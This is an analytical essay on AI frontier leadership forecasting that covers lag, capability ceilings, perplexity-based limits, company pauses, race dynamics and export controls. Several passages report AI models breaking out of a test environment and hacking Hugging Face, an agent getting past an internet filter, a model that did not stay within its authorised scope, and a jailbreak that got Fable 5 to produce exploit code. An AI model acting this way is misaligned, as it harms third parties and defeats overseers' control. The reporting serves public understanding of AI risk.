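### Pace and lag

If a follower repeats the leader's progress some months later, the distance between them is

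gap = pace × lag

The frontier advances about 15 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index, so a developer four months behind trails by 5 points (15 × 4/12). If progress slowed to 5 points a year, a four-month lag would be only 1.7 points, and if progress stopped, the gap would close.

The formula fits the one case where both the lag and the gap in points are known. Kimi K3's lag in July was 133 days. At 14 points a year, that comes to 5.1 points, and the actual gap to the leader was about five points.

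When the leader slows down, the gap takes about as long as the follower's lag to shrink to its new size, because the follower still has to cover the ground that the leader covered at the old pace. That is four months in this example, which is longer than most leadership contracts run.

Points on an index are also a rough unit. *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) argues that no existing scale of AI capability has equal steps, as the Celsius scale does. Scores can show which model is better, but a five-point gap in 2026 may not represent the same difference in capability as one in 2028.

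### The argument that everyone converges

Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, argue that developers with little money will end up close to the best. They start from a published estimate of how a model's prediction error, or loss, falls as its developer uses more computing power:

loss = 1070 × C^(−0.155) + 1.7

C is the number of arithmetic operations used in training, and 1.7 is a floor that loss can't go below, however much computing is used. Each doubling of C removes about 10% of the remaining loss above the floor, so each doubling reduces loss by less than the one before. Loss is the same quantity as log-perplexity, but these values come from different text than OpenAI's, so the two sets of numbers can't be compared.

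They then compare a small developer that always spends $1,000 on training with a leader that starts at $1,000 and spends about 3.6 times more every year. Both benefit from cheaper hardware, which gives 1.4 times as many operations per dollar each year, and from better methods, which make each operation count for 2.8 times as much. The small developer's effective computing power therefore grows 3.9 times a year and the leader's 14 times:

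gap in loss = 1070 × [(3.9^t × C₀)^(−0.155) − (14^t × C₀)^(−0.155)]

C₀ is what $1,000 buys at the start, about 10^20 operations, and t is the time in years. Putting in the numbers gives this path:

| Years | Leader's spending | Small developer's spending | Gap in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1,000 | $1,000 | 0 |
| 1 | $3,600 | $1,000 | 0.12 |
| 3.3 | $70,000 | $1,000 | 0.20 |
| 10 | $340 million | $1,000 | 0.09 |
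| 15 | $200 billion | $1,000 | 0.03 |

The gap peaks after about three years and then shrinks, even though the leader's advantage in spending keeps growing. Its timing depends heavily on the inputs. An older estimate of how loss falls with computing power puts the peak at about ten years. If methods improve sixfold a year, as Epoch AI estimates, the peak comes after 2.4 years. The post *catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* puts the rate of improvement for followers far higher, but a commenter objects that this result rests mainly on a few models, such as Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, whose developers are widely believed to have used extra computing power to make up for inefficient methods.

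The same curve applies to OpenAI's rivals. A company with half the leader's effective computing power has about 11% more loss above the floor. The absolute difference is noticeable while a lot of loss remains, but it becomes tiny as both companies approach the floor.

Gundlach and colleagues offer mixed evidence from real models. Models priced at $0.50 to $1 per million tokens have come much closer to the best models at any price. When they compared models by size instead, as a stand-in for training cost, the gap looked constant or even growing, and they call the data inconclusive.

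They also say the main weakness of their argument is that it assumes every developer trains on the same fixed body of human text. Developers now also use reinforcement learning and text written by other models, so one company's model may learn things that other companies' models don't. Small differences between models can also matter a great deal in long tasks. If one model gets each step right 99% of the time and another 98%, the first will finish a 50-step task without a mistake 61% of the time and the second 36%.

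### The argument that leaders stay ahead

Pilz and colleagues also start from falling costs. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. In their account, such savings let more people afford a given level of performance (the access effect) but also let large developers reach new levels (the performance effect). So without a ceiling, large developers keep discovering new capabilities first.

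In practice, the lead can widen further because large developers raise their spending faster than others, keep their best methods secret, and in some cases design their own chips.

The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Pilz and colleagues accept that a ceiling would cancel the performance effect and let followers catch up, and that quickly diminishing returns would do much the same. The papers differ on how much a small remaining advantage is worth. Pilz and colleagues point to contests such as share trading and lawsuits, where being slightly better can win everything. A leadership contract is similar, because it pays in full for a lead of one point. A company could therefore keep winning such contracts long after its advantage had stopped mattering to most customers.

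### What happened in 2026

Neither argument has been properly tested yet, because there is no sign of a technical ceiling. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) examined four measures of capability in April and found strong evidence of acceleration in three, which it attributes to reasoning models.

OpenAI's perplexity figures could easily have misled anyone who relied on that measure alone. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 came out almost three years apart but differ little in pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Anyone who tracked only perplexity would have concluded that capabilities had reached a ceiling, while OpenAI was making large gains by training its models to reason. Pretraining began to improve again with GPT-5.3.

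OpenAI and Anthropic were nevertheless level on Epoch's index in November. Progress had stayed fast, so the gap between their scores must have closed because the lag between them fell to almost nothing. Gundlach and colleagues describe a different process. Slower progress could hardly bring these two companies any closer, but it would matter more to developers several months behind.

Microsoft is one example of a developer catching up. It reports that its MAI-2 Base model has a log-perplexity of 0.819 on OpenAI's test data, close to the figure for the base model of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-5.6 Sol was on Arena by mid-July. MAI-2 Base is probably the model that Exame's *Microsoft usa 16 mil chips da Nvidia para treinar sua nova aposta* (2026) describes, which Microsoft trained on 16,000 Nvidia chips over 38 days in August and September. A lag of a few months would support the case for convergence,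 but Microsoft is an unusual follower because it holds a licence to OpenAI's models and other intellectual property until 2032. In October, its model also still needed the further training that turns a base model into a product.

The strongest evidence against convergence is that AI appears to be speeding up AI research. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, estimated that the pace of research at Anthropic had doubled by October, probably mainly because of automation (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI chief scientist thinks ‘perplexity’ might be the key*). The estimate ranged from a 30% gain to a tripling, and Anthropic limited what METR could examine and publish.

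Under the rough assumptions used earlier, a leader needs to do research about 20% faster than its rivals to hold a two-point lead. METR's lowest figure for Anthropic's speedup is higher than that, but it is relative to Anthropic's own past pace. If OpenAI and Google have sped up as much, none of the three gains on the others. OpenAI attributes its fast progress in 2026 mostly to long-term research and computing power, and only in small part to automation. However, Pachocki thinks AI could produce an "avalanche" of pretraining advances as soon as 2027.

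A capability ceiling would remove most of the advantage of faster research. A company that does research twice as fast would reach the ceiling sooner, but its rivals would later reach the same level.

### Smaller gaps and the odds

A follower's new model takes first place if it beats expectations by more than the gap. The measured result varies for two reasons: some releases really are better than others, and every measurement has an error. If both follow a normal distribution,

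P(a release takes first place) = Φ(−gap / √(s² + e²))

Here s is the spread in the real quality of releases, e is the error in the measured difference between two models, and Φ(x) is the share of a normal distribution below x. Epoch AI's interval for Kimi K3 implies an e of about 2 points. Suppose that s is also 2 points at today's pace and shrinks in proportion when progress slows. For a follower four months behind, the chances are:

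| Progress per year | Gap | Chance that a release takes first place |
|---|---|---|
| 15 points | 5 points | 4% |
| 5 points | 1.7 points | 21% |
| None | 0 | 50% |

The rise from 4% to 21% comes entirely from measurement error. With perfect measurement, slower progress would shrink the gap and the real differences between releases together, so the chance would be 0.6% at either pace. Slow progress makes the race more open mainly because the scores no longer reliably show who is ahead.

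If rivals release one such model a month, the overtaking rate rises from 0.04 to 0.21 per month, and the leader's chance of holding first place for six months falls from 79% to 28%. Slower progress might also mean fewer releases. If rivals released a third as many models, the leader's chance would fall only to 65%.

If progress stopped completely and the top models were truly equal, luck would decide their order. Each model would have the same chance of finishing first, so a company with several models would be more likely to lead than a company with one. For example, if seven equal models shared the top of a leaderboard and three were Google's, Google would have a 3/7 chance, or 43%, and a company with one model would have a 14% chance.

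The ranking could also stop changing. If no developer releases anything new, votes keep coming in for the existing models and their scores become more precise, so a model that is better by a single point may stay first for months. How much a technical ceiling changes the ranking therefore depends on whether companies keep releasing models that are different but no better.

Under a capability ceiling, developers would probably still compete on price and on how well they please the voters who rate their answers. *Microsoft AI bets on cheap specialist models instead of chasing the frontier* (Kobsik, 2026) describes competition already moving towards cost and towards software that sends each task to the cheapest suitable model. Microsoft says that one of its small models beats Anthropic's Mythos by 12 percentage points on a cybersecurity test at half the cost. The system behind that result still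 passes hard tasks to OpenAI's models, so frontier models still matter.

A company's current lead in capability should count for less in a forecast that extends beyond the point where AI reaches a technical ceiling. Its number of models, its prices and its skill at pleasing voters should count for more, in proportion to their effect on the measure the contract uses.

### A limit that developers would agree on

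On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how capable superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) may become relative to people. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they argue that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned system if it were far beyond their understanding. The limits would rise as safety techniques improve and people become more capable.

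Under the proposal, a developer would have to show at each threshold that it has sufficient safeguards before going further. For the first threshold, Altman and Brockman would focus on monitorability, or how well people can follow what a model is doing, because more capable models have proved harder to monitor. Eight days earlier, Pachocki had suggested one concrete milestone, a successor to the current method of reading the reasoning a model writes before it answers.

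No developer is yet subject to such a limit. Pachocki did not specify a first limit or a date, as PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) adds that OpenAI gave governments no role and set no penalty for violations, whereas Anthropic's Amodei asked Congress for legislation on the same day. Altman called the proposal a "high-level idea" whose details will matter a lot, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). Traders therefore have almost no reason to change their prices for December, though the proposal matters for 2027 and later.

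### Perplexity as the yardstick

OpenAI wants to base the thresholds on perplexity, together with other tests. Suppose a model reads a line of code and gives the correct next token a probability of 50%, the one after that 25% and the third 80%. Then

log-perplexity = −(ln 0.5 + ln 0.25 + ln 0.8) / 3 = (0.69 + 1.39 + 0.22) / 3 ≈ 0.77

Perplexity itself is e^0.77, or about 2.15. The model is on average as unsure as someone choosing between 2.15 equally likely tokens.

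This imaginary model predicts about as well as GPT-6 Astra, which scored roughly 0.78. Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" when models reach 0.68 to 0.70, though he doesn't know what they will be. OpenAI's best internal model was near 0.73 in November, about 0.03 from the upper edge of that range and about the same distance from the company's best released model.

A shared limit needs numbers that mean the same thing at every company, and at present they don't. One reason is that companies cut text into tokens differently. Take a passage of 400 bytes to which two models give exactly the same total probability, with a negative logarithm of 80:

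| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens in the passage | 100 | 125 |
| Log-perplexity (80 / tokens) | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| Bits per byte (80 / ln 2 / 400) | 0.29 | 0.29 |

The models predict equally well, but a limit of 0.70 would stop Model B and allow Model A to continue. Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's AI chief, suggests counting bits per byte, which removes the difference. Microsoft's 0.819 can be compared directly with OpenAI's figures only because Microsoft uses the same tokens and had permission to use the same test data.

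OpenAI's choice of test data is also a problem. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* reports that OpenAI measures its models on a held-out part of its own code. On that test, a company whose models have trained on similar code would score better than one whose models are stronger at everything else. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), citing TechCrunch, notes that outsiders also can't verify OpenAI's figures.

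Perplexity doesn't capture what a model gains after pretraining, such as learning to reason, and this is its biggest gap for forecasting. If a limit applied to perplexity alone, companies could keep competing on those gains, and whichever was best at them would probably lead. OpenAI plans to use other evaluations too, which might close this loophole, but it hasn't named them.

The lowest achievable perplexity is also unknown. OpenAI expects that as models approach it, smaller improvements will correspond to larger gains in intelligence. If so, a limit set 0.01 too low could allow much more capability than intended.

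### Who gains if everyone stops at one level

Suppose a limit covers capability as a whole and every developer obeys it. The leader reaches it and stops, and the others continue until they reach it too. At 15 points a year, the gaps close like this:

| Months after the leader stops | Follower 2 months behind | Follower 4 months behind |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.5 points | 5 points |
| 2 | 0 | 2.5 points |
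| 4 | 0 | 0 |

Under a capability ceiling, the companies furthest behind gain the most points. The leader loses its advantage within a few months and then has to compete on price, style and reliability. Companies with large existing businesses, such as Google and Microsoft, would be well placed for that because they can build an equally good model into products people already use.

Among the companies with published figures, a limit on perplexity would stop OpenAI first, since Microsoft's base model was still far above 0.70. thezvi reports that Anthropic has published no comparable number and that stock market rules may discourage it from publishing one before 14 December. Without figures from Anthropic and Google, outsiders can't tell which company would have to stop first overall.

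The followers' gain could be temporary. If the limit applied only to releasing stronger models, the leader could keep training them and would be ahead again as soon as the limit rose. A limit on development, which Pachocki proposes, would prevent this, but the leader could still use the waiting time to prepare better methods.

Thresholds with safeguards would also favor companies that are good at monitoring their models, since the first to show it can do this could go on to the next level while the others waited. A forecaster would then need to know which company is best at monitoring, and no leaderboard or contract measures that.

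### If some developers don't stop

One capable developer that ignores the limit can break a tie and take the lead. Suppose the American companies stop and a Chinese developer, starting 5.1 points behind (the gap implied by Kimi K3's lag), keeps improving by 14 points a year. It would catch up after 4.4 months and be 8.9 points ahead after a year.

That is probably too fast, because followers save time by copying leaders, and here the leaders would have stopped. If the Chinese developer's pace halved, it would need almost nine months to catch up and would be 1.9 points ahead after a year. The limit would still have changed who leads, but only narrowly, and a few months' delay in training could prevent that change.

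OpenAI says shared standards are needed so that cautious developers don't fall behind, and that its own pause in September came "at a real competitive cost". Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules* reports that OpenAI wants international standards to cover both open and closed models. Hindustan Times doubts that Anthropic and the developers of open-weight models will accept a shared cap on perplexity.

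A company could also break the limit in secret, since companies calculate their own perplexity. It could train a stronger model, use it only for research and report the perplexity of an older one. The leaderboard would still show a tie, and contracts on first place would pay out as if everyone had obeyed. The company's lead would become visible only when it released a better model, perhaps soon after the limit was raised.

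## How a slowdown would change the odds

A slowdown is a deliberate delay in training or releasing models. It tends to help the leader stay ahead if every developer slows down together, but a leader that slows down alone is more likely to be overtaken. The odds should move sooner for a postponed release, which can change a leaderboard within weeks, than for a postponed training run, whose effect takes months to appear.

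### Everyone slows down, or only the leader

The overtaking formula gives a first estimate of both effects. In August 2026, at an overtaking rate h of 0.095 per month, Anthropic had about a 65% chance of keeping first place on Arena for the 4.5 months to the end of the year. If every developer had halved its rate of releases, h would have halved as well:

P(Anthropic keeps first place) = e^(−0.0475 × 4.5) ≈ 81%

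Halving h always turns the leader's chance into its square root. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, where the lead changes more often, the same slowdown would raise the leader's chance from 24% to 49%.

If only the leader postpones its next model by six weeks, or about 1.4 months, its old model has to stay in front for that much longer while rivals release at their usual rate:

P(overtaken in the extra time) = 1 − e^(−0.095 × 1.4) ≈ 12%

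On Epoch's index, the risk would be about 36%.

These results assume that each release is as likely to take first place as before. If developers released half as often but put twice as much progress into each release, h might hardly fall.

A slowdown can also change the gaps between companies. If all developers halve their pace of progress on the same day, the gaps stay the same in points but double in time, so a two-point lead goes from about seven weeks to 14. If only the top companies slow down, the followers keep catching up. Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, compared the pauses of August to a yellow flag in Formula 1, when drivers slow down behind a safety car and may not overtake, though he noted that the AI companies had no formal agreement. The comparison also works in a way he didn't mention, because cars bunch up behind a safety car and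 the leader loses its time advantage before the restart.

Many people who want a slowdown want companies to avoid speeding up, not to release less often than they do today. In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, thezvi quotes Daniel Eth, who compares a pause to stepping on the brakes and pacing to not attaching a rocket engine to the car. If companies only avoid speeding up, h stays near its current value, and a forecaster has no reason to halve it.

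### How long a delay takes to show

A new model goes through pretraining, reinforcement learning, safety tests and release, and then has to collect votes on Arena. If a company delays an earlier stage, the effect takes longer to appear on the leaderboard.

Anthropic's delay of its next pretraining run, from November 2026 to January 2027, is at the early end. If the new model takes about as long as Fable 5.2 did, it will come out around June instead of late April. The delay would then mostly affect the one or two monthly contracts that settle between those dates, and would barely change the value of a March contract. For example, if Anthropic had a 40% chance of being first with the new model and a 10% chance without it, a contract settling in that window would be worth 30 cents less because of the delay.

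A pause in releases affects the leaderboard much sooner, but the company still has the model. Its researchers can keep using it, and the company can release the whole advance at once when the pause ends. In September, Elon Musk said he expected this kind of slowdown, in which research was unlikely to slow but companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. If a leader slips during a release pause, forecasters should therefore expect a sudden recovery later, on a date only the company knows.

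### Mythos and the OpenAI pauses

Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June 2026. In October Amodei wrote on X that the company had probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" as a result, according to *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical Tech Trenches blog post.

Withholding Mythos did not visibly hurt Anthropic in the Arena contracts. Anthropic won all five months with Claude Opus 4.6, and its price in Kalshi's year-end market rose from 21% in early February to 59% in mid-May. On Epoch's index, however, OpenAI stayed in first place until Anthropic released Fable 5 in June. Anthropic might have led that index for several more months if it had released Mythos.

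OpenAI's pauses began with an incident in July. Its models broke out of a controlled test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face and four other services, as Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) recounts. On 18 August the company described what it had stopped in OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026):

| What OpenAI stopped | Status on 18 August |
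|---|---|
| Running frontier models in research clusters where they could execute code or use tools with internet access | Restored in a more limited form, one workload at a time |
| Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Paused for two weeks |
| Its largest planned frontier reinforcement-learning run | Still on hold |
| Work on Astra that did not yet meet new security rules | Much of it still paused |

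OpenAI gave two reasons: the Hugging Face incident and early evidence that Astra might reach the "Critical" level for cyberattacks in OpenAI's safety framework. The company said the new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research".

Some of the slowdown continues after a pause ends. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring uses computing power equal to about 20% of what the monitored work uses. If everything the company did required that much extra computing power, a sixfold yearly improvement in methods would make up for it in about five weeks. The monitoring covers only part of the work, so the delay should be shorter.

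The first GPT-6 Astra topped Epoch's index in September despite the August pause. Two weeks of frontier progress is only about 0.6 points, and Astra led by two points.

OpenAI paused some work again in September. The Press Trust of India reported that after an agent in a training run got past an internet filter on the 20th, OpenAI paused training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported on the 28th that the company had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope.

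In September, OpenAI led Anthropic by two points on Epoch's index. When OpenAI released its next flagship, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, the two companies were level. The shelved model may be part of the reason, but Anthropic had also released Fable 5.2, and Epoch had changed its method.

Market prices don't show how much the pauses hurt OpenAI. Its chance in the year-end markets was 14.5% on Kalshi on 14 August and 9% on Polymarket on 27 September. These prices are hard to compare because they come from different exchanges, and between those dates OpenAI announced one pause, launched a flagship and began another pause. Its prices in the monthly markets on Arena were already too low to fall much, because it had not won a month since at least August 2025. OpenAI also has no public share price.

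In the same period, Anthropic also paused some of its work. The company said in a 31 August post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, that it had halted external cyber evaluations and, for several weeks, paused its higher-risk reinforcement-learning environments, the simulated settings in which a model practises tasks for reward. It still won the Arena contracts for August and September.

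### Anthropic's six-week delay

On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. He said the company wanted time to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve its alignment. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that no security incident prompted the decision and that the company would wait longer if necessary. Anthropic has also held back some general releases until it can detect misuse better.

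UA.News reports that Anthropic continued smaller research runs, which Amodei says will make up for part of the lost time. The company is also training sensitive models on isolated computer clusters and replacing outside software with its own, and it has fixed more than 18,000 internal vulnerabilities.

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks of frontier progress is about 1.7 points on Epoch's index, which would erase most of a two-point lead. On Arena, where Google was already first, a delayed rival would wait longer for a chance to retake the lead.

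Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% that day to $106.45, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. That added about $194 billion to the company's value, using the lower of the two share counts given earlier. It would be wrong to credit the delay with this, because, as Tech Trenches points out, the index provider MSCI was adding the stock to its global indexes at that day's close, which forced index funds to buy. The shares had also been recovering since 25 November, reaching about $91.88 at the previous close.

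The announcement also contained too little surprise for an event study, because investors had known about the delay for a month. In its prospectus of 26 October, Anthropic disclosed that it had recently chosen to delay pretraining a new base model "for more than a month", and warned that safety measures could slow it relative to competitors.

The prospectus also raises a problem for the Polymarket contract on whether Anthropic would pause training by the end of October. Whether a late start to one training run counts as a pause depends on the contract's wording.

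No known price on AI leadership covers the days just before and after 30 November, and the December contract settles too early for the delay to affect it.

Tech Trenches also objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date or can check the new one. The author still believes the company postponed something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. But until the model comes out, a forecaster can't independently check whether the delay is six weeks rather than four or ten.

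### Why companies race

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman set out the best-known model of such a race in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016). In its simplest version, two teams know each other's capabilities. Each picks a safety level between 0 and 1, which is the chance that its AI causes no disaster if it wins. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the higher value of capability minus safety wins.

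A team gets 1 if it wins without a disaster, 1 − e if its rival does, and 0 if there is a disaster. Here e is enmity, or how much a team minds losing to the other. The leader is ahead by Δ and chooses safety s. Its rival can win only by choosing safety below s − Δ, so winning is worth at most s − Δ to it, while losing is worth (1 − e) × s. The rival has no reason to cut corners as long as

s − Δ ≤ (1 − e) × s, which gives s ≤ Δ / e

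A leader can be more careful when it is further ahead and when the teams mind less about losing to each other. With a lead of 0.2 and full enmity (e = 1), the leader can maintain a safety level of only 0.2. If enmity falls to 0.5, it can maintain 0.4, and if the lead also doubles, 0.8.

Armstrong and his colleagues also found that adding teams can raise the danger, and that information about rivals' progress can too. A team that doesn't know how close its rivals are may keep a safety margin that it would give up if it knew the race was close. Public leaderboards give companies this kind of information.

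The model leaves out the harm an AI can do before anyone wins. OpenAI paused in August, during a very close race, after its models had attacked other companies. Such an incident harms the developer immediately, so a company may slow down even if it has little or no lead.

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the companies' position as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each company does better by racing, whatever the others do, even though all of them would prefer a joint slowdown to a race. A promise to slow down is then worth little without checks and penalties. But each company may instead be willing to slow down if it can be sure that the others will, in which case inspection alone might be enough.

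Anthropic's policy changed as the race model predicts. In February 2026 the company dropped a promise to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported that under the new policy it would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The reason was that a company pausing alone loses ground without stopping anyone else. By November, Anthropic was delaying a model by six weeks without a large lead, though that is much shorter than the open-ended pause it had once promised.

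The slowdown branch of *AI 2027* shows what it might take for a leader to slow down and stay ahead. The fictional OpenBrain finds evidence that its most advanced system is working against it and votes to slow down. The US president then uses the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct industry, to move most of the trailing American companies' computing power to OpenBrain, raising its share of the world's AI computing power from 20% to 50%. Without that transfer, OpenBrain would be slowing down alone, and its rivals could use the time to catch up.

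*Coordinated Pausing*, an older proposal, describes how all developers could pause when one of them finds dangerous capabilities in a model. It cites a survey of 51 experts in which 93% thought a company should pause in that situation. If the others pause too, the company that reports the problem doesn't lose its place for being careful. A forecaster would then treat one company's incident as a slowdown for everyone, which favours whoever is leading at the time.

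### The case for pacing

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (12 September 2026), Amodei gave two reasons to slow down. First, he said AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build the next generation of AI (recursive self-improvement). Second, the Hugging Face attack had convinced him that a more capable swarm of equally misaligned agents could do catastrophic damage. He thought such a swarm might be able to take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months.

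He argued that a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous behaviour. Researchers can learn a lot about it from today's models, and he believes an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk. He uses "pacing" to mean that companies take enough time to make each model safe, without halting training.

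His plan has three steps. Independent evaluators would work inside each company with access like an employee's, companies in democratic countries would agree on standards and limits, and governments would seek agreement with authoritarian states, including China. Anthropic committed to the first step alone, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same. The second step may need government support because some forms of coordination between competitors are legally difficult.

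In the second essay, on 30 November, Amodei still called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He proposed principles for a law and described steps Anthropic had already taken.

### Waiting periods before a model helps build the next

Two of these measures limit the use of a new model in AI research. Amodei wants a law that would bar companies from using a significantly more capable model to improve future models during its first 60 to 90 days. A government agency could extend that period substantially. In the meantime, Anthropic is trying a 14-day version on itself, which applies to each model that advances the frontier and exempts safety and security work.

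A waiting period delays a company by less than its full length, because researchers keep working with the previous model. If the new model would make research faster by a fraction g, then

delay = length of the waiting period × g / (1 + g)

| Waiting period | New model speeds up research by 20% | New model doubles the pace |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 2 days | 7 days |
| 60 days | 10 days | 30 days |
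| 90 days | 15 days | 45 days |

METR estimated that the pace of research at Anthropic doubled over a year in which the company released several models. A single new model probably adds much less speed, so the 20% column is likely closer to the truth.

The 14-day hold should hardly affect the odds. At the August rate, even a seven-day delay would add only about a 2% chance of being overtaken on Arena. A 90-day period could matter more, especially if it recurred several times a year. Three such periods at 20% would delay a company by 45 days a year, or nearly two points on Epoch's index.

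The delay would mainly hurt the company that is ahead and uses AI most heavily in its own research. A follower whose new model only matches the frontier might not have to wait at all, depending on how the law defined "significantly greater capabilities". A company that still relies mostly on human researchers would lose little even if it had to wait. If every company faced the same rule, the leader would keep its current lead but find it harder to widen a small lead substantially.

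Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls the 14-day hold hopelessly short. He supposes that six more generations of models remain before humans lose control, so six holds would gain 84 days if all progress stopped during each one. If researchers keep working with the older model during the holds, and each new model doubles the pace of progress, the gain is at most 42 days.

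He also objects that Anthropic won't adopt the longer period unless its rivals do. Häggström supports SURA ("Stop Unilaterally and Raise Awareness"), the position that a company on course for catastrophe should stop regardless of what its competitors do. Scott Alexander has argued against it, and Zvi Mowshowitz and Vitalik Buterin have replied in its defence.

The frontier moves by about 1.25 points a month, so under SURA a company that stopped for good would lose a two-point lead in under two months and be about 13 points behind after a year. Supporters of stopping accept losing the lead because their concern is the risk of disaster.

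### Who benefits from a slowdown

*Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) points out that the call to slow down came from the company that was winning. The arithmetic gives this point some support, since Anthropic held first place on Arena in September and a slowdown by everyone would have improved its chance of staying there. But a leader who fears an accident would propose much the same thing as one who wants to protect its position, so this doesn't show that Amodei was insincere. The delay in pretraining is better evidence of sincerity than the call for a joint slowdown, because it slows Anthropic without slowing its rivals.

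Amodei argues that a leader can pull other companies towards safer practices. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi replies that a company can also do this from second or joint first place, which Amodei partly concedes. If so, Anthropic could give up some of its lead and keep most of its influence. thezvi also reports that the companies have not given evaluators the full employee-like access they promised, partly to protect trade secrets. That makes a joint slowdown harder to check.

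An agreement to slow down would have to include enough companies to keep those outside it from gaining on its members. In September, Alberto wrote in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Anthropic and OpenAI dominated the frontier and that others would find it hard to catch up. Google took first place on Arena the following month. If Anthropic and OpenAI alone had agreed to slow down, Google would have gained on both. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, publicly supported Amodei's proposal, but his support doesn't commit Google to a schedule.

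Alberto also reports that President Trump rejected a slowdown and that China's side called the proposal a "Cold War playbook". Without government involvement, companies can make only the agreements that competition law allows, so a forecaster should consider short unilateral delays more likely than a long joint one.

### Whether Chinese developers would take the lead

Amodei says the leading American companies are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts the gap at six to seven months and argues that it would be 13 to 14 if Chinese developers couldn't follow American ones. It calls this "drafting", after cyclists who save energy by riding behind the leader. Drafting includes training on the answers of American models (distillation), copying proven methods, and buying the same training data later at a lower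 price.

The top American developers have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones, and the research group IFP estimates that this alone should give them a lead of about 13 months. Distillation closes about half of that gap, leaving a lead of six to seven months. Sixteen is four doublings, so each halving of American computing power would shorten the lead by roughly 13/4, or a little over three months. If American companies halved the computing power they use to develop new capabilities, they would therefore keep about half of their current lead. ChinaTalk likewise concludes that limits on computing power would eliminate part of the lead but probably not all of it.

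If American companies keep their best models private for an extra six months, Chinese developers must wait six months longer to learn from them. ChinaTalk expects the true gap between American and Chinese models to stay about the same or even widen.

The gap on a public leaderboard could still close, because the leaderboard wouldn't include the unreleased American models. The earlier estimate for a capability ceiling also applies here. A Chinese developer would catch up in a little over four months at its current pace, or in almost nine months if the lack of new American models halved that pace.

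Which of these happens depends on how well Chinese developers can advance without American models to copy. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its new safeguards have cut the data distillers collect by 90 to 99%, but it expects attackers to find ways around the safeguards. In programming, followers can learn from a model even if its reasoning is hidden, because the code it writes and the tools it calls remain visible.

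During a long pause in releases, a Chinese company could win a monthly contract while the American companies kept or extended their lead in models that outsiders could not test.

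## How regulation would change the odds

A government can affect who leads the frontier by blocking or delaying a particular model, which may change a leaderboard within days. It can also make AI development more expensive for some companies than for others, which takes much longer to matter. The clearest case of a block came in June 2026, when a US order led Anthropic to take its strongest public model offline for 19 days, though Anthropic still won that month's contract.

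### The order against Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, on 9 June. Fable 5 went to the public with strong safeguards, while Mythos 5 went only to selected partners for defensive cybersecurity. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that Amazon researchers then got around the safeguards with prompts that led Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one.

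Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly called US officials on 11 June, according to Kalshi. The next day Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter placing both models under export controls, which barred all foreign nationals from using them, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it shut both models off for everyone.

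The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, calls this the first known US use of export controls against a particular frontier model. Earlier controls mainly covered chips and other hardware. Older Claude models, including Opus 4.8, stayed available.

Anthropic complied but disputed the reason for the order. It said that several weaker models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested, even its own small Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit. Anthropic ran these tests itself and stood to benefit from the results. If the results were right, the order removed an American model while a Chinese model with the same ability stayed available.

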